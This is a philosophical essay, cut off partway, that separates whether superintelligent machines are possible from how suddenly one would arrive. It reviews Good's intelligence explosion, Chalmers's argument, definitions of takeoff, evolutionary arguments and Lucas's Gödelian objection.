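# Whether a superintelligent machine is possible, as a separate question from how suddenly one would arrive

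## What the two questions ask

A superintelligence is a machine, or a collection of machines, that far exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. None exists. The stage before it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks, and many of the largest AI companies hope to build one within a decade. People have argued since the early days of computing over whether machines could get from AGI to superintelligence. They have also argued over how quickly this would happen, and they tend to conflate the two questions.

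The first question is whether a superintelligent machine is possible. The second is how suddenly one would arrive, which includes how long the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would take (researchers call this passage the takeoff) and whether anyone would have warning. Someone can consistently think that superintelligence is possible and that it will take two centuries of incremental, well-publicised work.

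People have long answered both questions at once. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good gave the lasting version in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people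 need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

In that paragraph, Good gives no reason to think that anyone can build the first machine, and argues only about what follows if someone does. Good also doesn't say how long the process would take. A series of machines, each designing a better one, could take a week or a century, and the impression of speed comes mostly from the word "explosion". AI helps produce better AI, which then helps more with the next round, a mechanism researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere, in a sentence reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The fact that nobody did counts against Good's timetable, but it is little evidence about whether such a machine is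 possible or how suddenly one would arrive.

### How high the bar stands

Good required the machine to beat any individual person, however clever, at everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was a little more lenient in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, as Fitch quoted it to him in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, covers any mind that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that still lost to people at cryptic crosswords could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's. Bostrom also has a far more demanding notion, strong superintelligence, which Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) gives as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal".

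In *The Singularity*, a philosophical paper on Good's idea, Chalmers (2010) defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. It is hard to see how anyone would measure that distance, and Chalmers grants that the levels assume some measure on which different systems can be ranked. Chalmers also stipulates that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence, so a computer copy of an average person's mind running a thousand times faster would still be AI, not AI+.

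*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a more concrete test. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts, a group about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. It must do this on virtually all tasks, so AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, does not qualify.

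The date of 2010 matters because people perform better with better tools. In the extreme case, a group of people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. Limiting people to 2010 tools and ten years rules this out. Genewein and colleagues considered another test, "human obsolescence", which a machine passes when adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because people would still have to decide which of the machine's products were worth having.

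Where the bar stands changes the answer to the first question. Genewein and colleagues allow that a machine at human-expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence as well. No single person is an expert at everything, after all. On that low bar most of the case for possibility is already in hand: for each ability there is a living expert who has it, so nature plainly permits it, and what remains open is whether one machine can combine them. The 2010 bar has no such proof by example. No individual has ever out-thought an entire research field over a decade, so anyone who says a machine could do it has to argue from something else, such as the ease of copying software and speeding it up. (Under the DeepMind definition a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A very large, fast, well-organised crowd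 of copies might therefore pass, even if no one copy rose above Chalmers's first rung.)

The answer to the second question also depends on definitions. Takeoff begins at AGI and ends at superintelligence, so a lower bar for AGI or a higher bar for superintelligence makes it longer. Two forecasters could agree, year by year, on everything machines will be able to do, yet one could report a takeoff of one year and the other a takeoff of fifteen. The definition of AGI is no more settled than that of superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of concepts with different bars. One, which OpenAI uses in its charter, is based on economic impact and leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" of them means. Another is the versatility of a well-educated adult. A third, "top human-expert dominating AI", requires a system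 to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a forecaster measures from the third definition to the low bar for superintelligence, takeoff takes roughly no time.

Some researchers would stop using humans as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities, so "human-level" generality is a poor point of reference. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new skills, including skills humans lack. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had raised a related worry years earlier, that people's own point of view will distort any measure of intelligence they devise. Chalmers, in a later reply to critics, answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That seems right. Speed of learning may be the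 better target for engineers, but the question of whether a machine could beat humans at virtually every mental task is still clear enough.

### Four senses of "possible"

"Superintelligence is impossible" can mean at least four different things, and people often offer evidence for one as though it settled another.

The weakest requirement is that the description be logically consistent. A chess program that wins every game, including games against an exact copy of itself, is logically impossible because whenever one copy wins, the other loses. The definitions above contain no obvious contradiction, though some critics have looked for a hidden one.

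Physical possibility is a stricter condition than logical possibility. Chalmers discusses a scenario in which machines pass every finite level of speed and intelligence within a few years, and concedes that relativity and quantum mechanics, as physicists now accept them, rule it out. A finite supply of energy would also rule it out, even under classical mechanics. But AI++ is a finite level, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are close to the physical limit. A machine is possible in principle if neither logic nor physics forbids it, even if no one could find out how to build it.

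In a third sense, a superintelligent machine is possible only if it is attainable, meaning that people, or machines people build, could actually construct it. The laws of nature might allow such a machine even if nobody could ever find a design for it. The design might be like the setting that opens a lock with a million dials, which a person could physically dial but would never find by trial.

Superintelligence could be attainable and still never be built. Chalmers qualifies all his conclusions with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. A treaty that kept every laboratory from building superintelligence would make it no less attainable. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not always clear. A shortage of some resource might count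 as bad luck, or it might mean that people never had the capacity in the first place.

In the narrowest sense, "possible" means attainable with present methods, which roughly means training larger neural networks with more computing power and data. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up, a shift to a new paradigm, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement. Someone who expects scaling to stall can still think that one of the other three might succeed.

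Each of these four senses is stricter than the one before, since whatever present methods can reach is attainable, whatever is attainable obeys physics, and whatever obeys physics is free of contradiction. A contradiction in the idea of superintelligence would therefore rule it out in all four senses, whereas proof that present methods will stall would rule it out only in the last. Two of Chalmers's critics show the difference. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine of the more powerful class that Bringsjord thought superintelligence would need. If that were sound, no amount of time or money would help. Igor Aleksander argued, among other things, that existing AI showed human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers replied that this might weaken a forecast of years, perhaps of decades, but did little to weaken a claim about centuries.

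### Three senses of "without warning"

People who say that superintelligence would arrive without warning may mean that the transition would be short, that capability would jump, or that people would fail to foresee or notice what was happening. Any of these can occur without the others.

The length of the passage is measured in clock time. Barnett reports Bostrom's scale, on which a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, instead describes a slow takeoff as one that unfolds over months or years, so a two-year passage is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow by the textbook's definition. Much of the apparent disagreement about speed is probably only a difference in how writers define these words.

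Barnett uses the researcher Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuous advance, or jump, as one that pushes some measure of progress well above what one would have expected from past progress. The size of the jump is the number of years that earlier progress would have taken to produce the same gain. If scores on a test have risen by 5 points a year and a new system adds 50 points at once, that is a ten-year jump. Barnett points out that the choice of trend matters. Technology moved much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so an extrapolation made in 1800 would have been badly wrong unless its maker had foreseen the industrial revolution.

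Whether people foresee or notice superintelligence arriving is a fact about them, separate from whether progress jumps. Warning means that people have evidence in time that superintelligence is about to arrive, and recognise it as such. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that progress may look smooth afterwards, once everyone knows which measure to plot, even if it did not look smooth to those living through it. The textbook chapter separates speed from continuity, and rightly says that a fast takeoff can follow a smooth curve and a slow one can contain jumps. But it then describes continuity as a measure of "surprise", and the two are better kept apart because people can see a jump coming.

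Suppose a laboratory discovers a rule that predicts what its systems can do from their computing power. It publishes the rule and announces that an enormous data centre will open on 1 March of the following year. According to the rule, human-level AI will appear there on the first day and superintelligence four days later. Rivals check the calculations, parliaments hold hearings, and on 5 March the prediction comes true. The change from human-level AI to superintelligence took four days, and capability rose far above the earlier yearly trend, but everyone had a year's warning.

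Suppose that machines improve by a small, steady amount every year for thirty years. The standard tests only go up to the level of a good graduate, so once machines reach full marks in year twelve, the published scores stay flat. Some firms know that the machines are still improving but don't disclose it. In year thirty, investigators find that a superintelligence has been running a large part of the economy since year twenty-six. The public missed its arrival completely, even though there was no short transition or sudden jump.

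A sudden jump in progress doesn't guarantee a short transition to superintelligence, either. One clever method might deliver ten years of progress overnight and leave another forty years' worth still to be made. The date of arrival is a separate question, which the textbook chapter calls "timelines". Takeoff could be complete in an afternoon even if nobody builds a superintelligence until 2150.

### How one answer limits the other

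If a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly, then it was possible to build one, and neither physics nor logic forbids it. But such a machine could also be possible and arrive slowly, or never arrive. If no such machine is possible, the question of how suddenly one would arrive does not apply.

With probabilities the relation becomes a multiplication:

P(sudden arrival) = P(someone builds it) × P(arrival is sudden, if someone builds it)

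Ana, a hypothetical forecaster, gives a probability of 0.9 to superintelligence ever being built and 0.1 to it arriving suddenly if it is built. Her probability of a sudden arrival is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which leaves 0.81 for a gradual arrival and 0.10 for none. Ben, another hypothetical forecaster, gives only 0.3 to superintelligence ever being built, but 0.6 to it arriving suddenly if it is. His probability of a sudden arrival is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, twice Ana's, which leaves 0.12 for a gradual arrival and 0.70 for none. A poll that asked only about sudden superintelligence would count Ana as the sceptic, even though Ben is much more doubtful that superintelligence will ever be built.

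The product can't be larger than its first factor, so a proof that superintelligence is impossible would reduce Ben's 0.18 to zero, whatever he believes about speed. It would also leave the second factor undefined, because computing it would mean dividing zero by zero. Evidence that the transition must be slow might instead cut his 0.6 to 0.05, which would lower the probability of sudden arrival to 0.015 but need not change his 0.3 for superintelligence itself.

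The two questions are logically separate, but the same evidence can bear on both. How far it does depends on which routes to superintelligence a person thinks are open. Someone who believes that runaway self-improvement is the only way to get past the human level, for example, will treat evidence against runaway self-improvement as evidence against superintelligence too.

Some writers answer the two questions separately. In the blog post *The Singularity* (2012), Danaher arranges the possible views on a scale from no human-level AI, through AI and AI+, to a full intelligence explosion. Danaher gave AI+ a probability of about 0.75 and declined to give one for the explosion. Barnett warns against confusing "no takeoff", the view that AI will not push economic growth to very high rates, with the view that nobody will ever develop superintelligent computers. Genewein and colleagues distinguish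 the question of how smart machines can get in principle from the question of how quickly they will get smarter.

Chalmers's argument has two versions, one without dates and one with. In the dated version, human-level AI comes "before long", which Chalmers reads as within centuries, and each later step comes "soon after", within decades. The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting, arguing that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce such intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored timing. A reader can therefore accept the undated version and reject the dated one, but loses much of what Chalmers wanted to establish.

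Chalmers also remarks that the intelligence explosion and the "speed explosion" are logically independent. Speed here means how fast computers run, so this is a different distinction from the one between possibility and suddenness, though the two are easy to confuse. In a speed explosion, human-level machines design processors that run twice as fast. The faster machines then need only half as long for the next doubling, and so on. This could happen without any gain in intelligence. Conversely, each machine could design a more intelligent successor without anything running faster.

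Chalmers's example combines the two questions. Each generation of machines needs two years of its own subjective time to design the next, which is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. In calendar time, the first step takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the total never reaches four years. Without the doubling of speed, every step takes two years. If intelligence could be measured in units, a hundredfold gain at 10 per cent a step would need 49 steps, which would take 98 years without the doubling and less than four with it. Good's mechanism, in which each machine designs a better one, operates in both cases.

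## Philosophical arguments that superintelligence is possible

Good's mechanism starts only once somebody has built a machine that beats people at designing machines. Chalmers tried to supply the missing start, and laid out the whole argument in steps so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step fails:

1. Before long, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
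3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

In this argument, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. The three premises are called equivalence, extension and amplification. The conclusion follows if they are true, so the case for it depends on the separate arguments for each premise.

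Chalmers attaches the proviso "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. Some people object that this makes the argument trivial, since anything will happen unless something prevents it. But not every obstacle counts as a defeater. If people lack the capacity to build AI, for example, the equivalence premise is false.

### Copying a brain

The main argument for the equivalence premise is that people could emulate the human brain, the one human-level system they already have. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its owner's behaviour. Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be AI. Biology supports the first claim, since other organs seem to be complicated systems of parts that obey laws, and the brain appears to be no exception. People should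 be able to emulate the brain because a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes. And if behaviour is the test of intelligence, something that behaves like a person is, almost by definition, as intelligent as one.

Aleksander objected that people could not design anything more intelligent than themselves without a complete theory of their own psychology. Chalmers replied that researchers might first emulate a brain by brute force, without such a theory, and then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy.

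Lucas and Penrose have argued that no computer could match the human mind, but even if they were right, a superintelligent machine need not be a computer. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that relies on unusual quantum processes, and if brains can use those, an artificial device presumably could too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, but artificial neural networks don't work that way either, and people can build those. A nonphysical mind that steers the brain would, however, block the argument if nobody could simulate or build one. Chalmers, who has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, sees little evidence for a mind of this kind, but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

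The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a computer might reproduce everything a person says and does and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but sets the point aside by measuring intelligence purely by a system's outputs. That is the right approach here, because the usual definitions of superintelligence concern what a machine can do. A machine that outperformed a whole research field would meet them even if it understood nothing. When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield insisted on understanding, Chalmers answered that his argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. Searle would reject this reply, because he would deny that a brain emulation understands anything.

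The weakest step is the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain. A simulation can follow physics as closely as one likes, but this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. Simulating every particle in a brain would probably take far more computing power than anyone will ever have, so emulation is attainable only if a coarser description, perhaps of cells and their connections, captures what matters for intelligent behaviour. One commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, the rest of the brain's structure within another century, and the body and its surroundings within a third. These are guesses, but a critic who wants to show that emulation is unattainable has to argue that even three centuries, or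 thirty, would not be enough.

### Repeating what evolution did

A second argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it.

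The existence of human beings proves that human-level intelligence is physically possible. It is much weaker evidence that engineers could find a way to build it, because evolution may have been extremely lucky.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities. Most planets with life might eventually produce human-level intelligence, or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ might, because workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. In both cases, everyone who wonders how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Humans therefore can't tell which possibility is true just from having evolved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

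The self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone who knows all this finds that she is in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who exists. Her chance of being in one of the first ten rooms is 100 per cent on heads and one per cent on tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that her own existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she considers her room number, which exactly offsets the evidence from the room number, so her answer should be one half.

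If people reason as though they were random members of the class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that they evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. If they also favour hypotheses with more observers, easy evolution gains a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ over hard evolution, enough to outweigh any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that under the same rule, anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it is real. That seems a good reason not to rest the case for AI on this rule.

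The selection effect does not undermine all the biological evidence. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they will not necessarily find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved the ability to remember, communicate visually and use tools. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, also make tools. So evolution produced fairly clever animals from very simple nervous systems more than once. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve relatively easily, there may be a hard step between a crow and a human, or the worm-like ancestor may by great luck have had a kind of brain that was easy to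 extend.

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence may require several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the steps tend to spread out across the habitable period, and the time left after the last one is typically about as long as the gap between steps. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests only a handful of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that, with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The same reasoning makes it very likely that at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

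Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. Chalmers relied on that argument less than on the argument from brain emulation, which seems right, because people who copy a brain don't have to repeat evolution's search, however lucky that search was.

Rerunning evolution on a computer would be a poor way to build AI in any case. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The best supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and even a century of continued hardware progress would not be enough. Engineers could leave out much of what happened in evolution, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, but nobody knows whether that would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.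 In practice they have taken another route that Chalmers left open, machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data or experience.

### Going past the human level

The argument for the extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method. A method of building intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve the method to build more intelligent systems. If AI comes from such a method, then by definition people will be able to extend it, and doing so will yield AI+. The only premise left to establish is that AI will come from an extendible method.

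Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method does not produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is another, because a more faithful emulation is only closer to the original brain. Emulation on its own therefore gives no path to AI+, even though it is the strongest support for the equivalence premise. Chalmers argues, however, that emulation would help people find an extendible method. Researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, alter them, and study them to learn how thinking works.

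Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, as they have with neural networks over the past decade. Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws, formulas that relate a system's performance to the computing power behind it, have predicted improvements well over a limited range, although simple versions sometimes fail. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because present systems already are. That makes the extension premise easier to believe, but AI+ has to be more intelligent overall than the most intelligent human, and a system at the human median with some superhuman skills may be well short of that.

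If humans sit at a limit of intelligence, as a critic could reply, it would be a strange coincidence that evolution had recently reached it. The limit could be that nothing can be more intelligent, or that more intelligent systems exist in principle but no easy path leads to them from systems like us. Even the computer scientist Drew McDermott, a wholehearted sceptic who commented on the 2010 paper, agreed that it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible. Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection did not favour intelligence alone. Better brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits, so the human brain is probably a compromise.

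The worry about paths is harder to dismiss. People who improve a design only by small changes might reach a point where every small change makes it worse, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers replies that a mind can be changed in an enormous number of directions, and that designers can also leap to a promising design some distance away. Designers do make such leaps, but this does not show that they could find the one they needed.

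### Whether each machine can build a better one

For the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's paragraph into a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The induction then has three lines:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
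- For every n greater than zero, if there is an AIₙ then, absent defeaters, there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The opening line is true by definition. To make sure the gains add up to superintelligence, one can treat δ as a ratio and require AI++ to be some fixed number of times as intelligent as a human, say a hundred. If each machine were twice as intelligent as its maker, seven generations would be enough. This assumes a scale on which "a hundred times as intelligent" means something. The scale also has to match reasonably well what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, because one could always rescale intelligence so that the argument failed.

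McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that the definitions exclude such a series, because every step has to be at least δ. He is right, but one can then doubt the middle line of the argument, because there may not always be a next machine that meets the definition.

According to the proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the other's best. Chalmers gives three ways this might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Each gain in intelligence may produce a smaller one. Or intelligence may have little to do with design ability, so that a more intelligent machine is no better at designing machines.

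The evidence offered for the thesis is thin. Chalmers observes that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections that seem right. The first is that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it provides little evidence about whether gains would persist through many rounds of improvement. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

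Chalmers retells a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we trained a superteacher, someone better at teaching than any existing teacher, that person could train still better teachers, because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and the result would be a "teaching explosion". The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. One likely reason is that pupils' brains have limits, which machine designers could perhaps avoid by changing the hardware and the architecture. Another is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, a problem that machine design avoids only if the proportionality thesis is true.

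The induction would still work if proportionality held only within one class of machines that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Even so, the amplification premise is the least secure of the three. Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and admits he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

### If intelligence is not one quantity

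The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single thing that one can measure in any system, which many researchers doubt. People who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others, but that correlation might not hold in machines, which can be superb at some tasks and poor at tasks people find easy.

Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be a specific ability that amplifies itself, meaning that people can build systems with more of it than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Programming might be an example. Let H be another ability that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. H doesn't need to keep pace with G, as long as for any level of H, a high enough level of G guarantees it. Then, absent defeaters, G will grow from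 machine to machine, and H will eventually grow with it, however slowly.

This removes the need for a single scale, but it requires the link between G and H to hold for almost every ability H, because the definition of superintelligence covers virtually all intellectual tasks. A machine might become an extraordinary programmer and remain a poor judge of character. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations a substantive open question and suggests a partial answer. A machine that programs well but lacks some other ability may be able to build a separate system that has it. The extraordinary programmer could perhaps write a program that judges character well, which would be enough, since a superintelligence may be a collection of machines. This seems plausible for many abilities, but it helps less where nobody can say what counts as success, because the new system then can't be tested.

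### The argument without its dates

Deleting "before long" and "soon after" leaves an argument purely about possibility, which claims only that people, or machines people build, could construct each kind of machine. The equivalence premise then becomes much easier to defend, because the brain's complexity is mostly a reason to expect delay. The extension premise also becomes easier to defend, since it now requires only that somebody could eventually improve on the method that produced AI.

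Chalmers's induction includes no timescale. To conclude that superintelligence would follow "soon after" AI+, he has to add a separate assumption, that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than brains. The version without a timescale doesn't rely on any trend in computing power, though critics sometimes object that the whole argument just extrapolates from one. Chalmers thinks that software is the bigger obstacle to AI and that hardware trends are a poor guide to when it will come.

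Removing the dates protects the amplification premise against some kinds of diminishing returns but not others. If each improvement takes more work than the last but is just as large, progress slows, but superintelligence remains attainable given enough time and resources. If the improvements themselves shrink fast enough, their total never exceeds a certain limit. Much of Thorstad's evidence against an intelligence explosion is of the first kind, such as the growing amount of research needed for each new discovery. Thorstad argues against rapid, sustained growth, but grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and says that the reasons for scepticism do not make an explosion physically impossible.

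Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, argues that the argument proves both too much and too little. If the reasoning were right, superintelligence would probably exist already. Advanced civilisations would run so many simulated worlds that we are probably living in one, and its superintelligent makers would destroy us before we became a threat to them. Prinz concludes that one of the defeaters is almost certain to occur. Chalmers replies that most simulations would probably go unobserved, with millions running at once so that their makers could collect statistics at the end, and that such makers would have little to fear from us. Whoever is right, the objection doesn't count against the possibility of superintelligence, because Prinz's own scenario includes superintelligent beings.

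### Routes that need no recursion

Even if the proportionality thesis is false, superintelligence may still be attainable, because a human-level machine would have advantages that no human has. Genewein and colleagues note that software can take in several books in seconds. With more computing power, it can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move to a better computer. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause and restart the copies as needed. The copies can also share what they learn directly, whereas people have to put their experience into words that others may not understand. All these advantages grow with computing power.

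If a machine were only as good as a human expert at every intellectual task, and its owner ran 50,000 copies at ten times human speed, the copies would do as much thinking in one year as 50,000 experts do in ten. That is about the amount of work in the DeepMind test for superintelligence, and no copy would have to improve itself or design a successor to do it. The copies would still have to outperform the experts, not just match them, but they could share their memories, and their owner could train some as specialists and then copy those. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near the human level, at least if collectives of AI systems count as well as single systems.

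Speed and copying also address the weakness of emulation, which is that a perfect copy of an average brain is only an average mind. An emulation of an expert's brain would be software, so people could run it faster and in large numbers. Chalmers similarly argues that a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not as far as we are beyond a mouse. This is in slight tension with the earlier stipulation that speed alone is not intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that the two are hard to distinguish.

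Another possibility is to improve human brains through genetics, drugs, surgery or implants. Chalmers counts a brain with electronic parts as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person could be AI+. But living tissue is slow, and the brain's architecture may impose other limits, so enhancement that keeps a biological core is probably a first stage at best.

Copying and speed have limits as well. If one mind lacks the idea needed to solve a problem, a thousand identical minds may all lack it. Faster thinking is little help to a biologist who has to wait for cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues also mention an argument by N. Lawrence that the slowness of human communication is partly a strength, because it forces people to form deep models and abstractions that machines with fast connections may never need to develop. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of those abstractions,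 but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

The argument from many fast copies is therefore a good one for superintelligence in the DeepMind sense, which means outperforming a large organisation. It assumes that people can build a machine at the level of a human expert and can afford to run a great many copies of it quickly. The argument is weaker for AI++, a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a mouse's, because a crowd of experts might never have a thought that was beyond every expert in it.

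## Attempted proofs that it is impossible

The argument from many fast copies requires a machine at the level of a human expert, and some critics hold that nobody will ever build one. A few have offered what they regard as proof. If one of these proofs is sound, superintelligence is impossible too, because a machine that far exceeds people at virtually all intellectual tasks must at least match them at most of those tasks. It would then be pointless to ask how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Showing that the proofs fail would not answer that question.

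### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Such a system consists of fixed axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them, and it is consistent if the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed that in any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic, some true statements about numbers have no proof.

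For any such system S, Gödel constructed a statement G about numbers that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S could prove G, a calculation within S would confirm that the proof exists, so S would also prove the opposite of G and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, and since that is what G amounts to, G is true.

Lucas moves from this theorem to minds in four steps:

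1. Every machine is a concrete version of some formal system, so it can produce as true only what that system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel statement of its own. Lucas (2003) explained in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his original paper, that the paper was meant to show that minds are not Turing machines, which are idealised computers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument succeeded, nobody could build a machine with human cognitive abilities, even in principle.

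The weak point is the third step. Gödel's proof shows a human reader only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that conditional too. To assert G outright, the reader also has to know that S is consistent, and Lucas's argument requires that people can know this about every consistent system a machine might embody. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, calls this premise problematic. Suppose we add to ordinary arithmetic, as an axiom, an unproved conjecture that every even number has some property that can be checked by calculation. The enlarged system is inconsistent if the conjecture has a counterexample, because a calculation would expose it, and consistent otherwise. A person who could always recognise a consistent system could therefore recognise every true conjecture of this kind without proving it. Mathematicians cannot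 do this, and have spent centuries on single conjectures.

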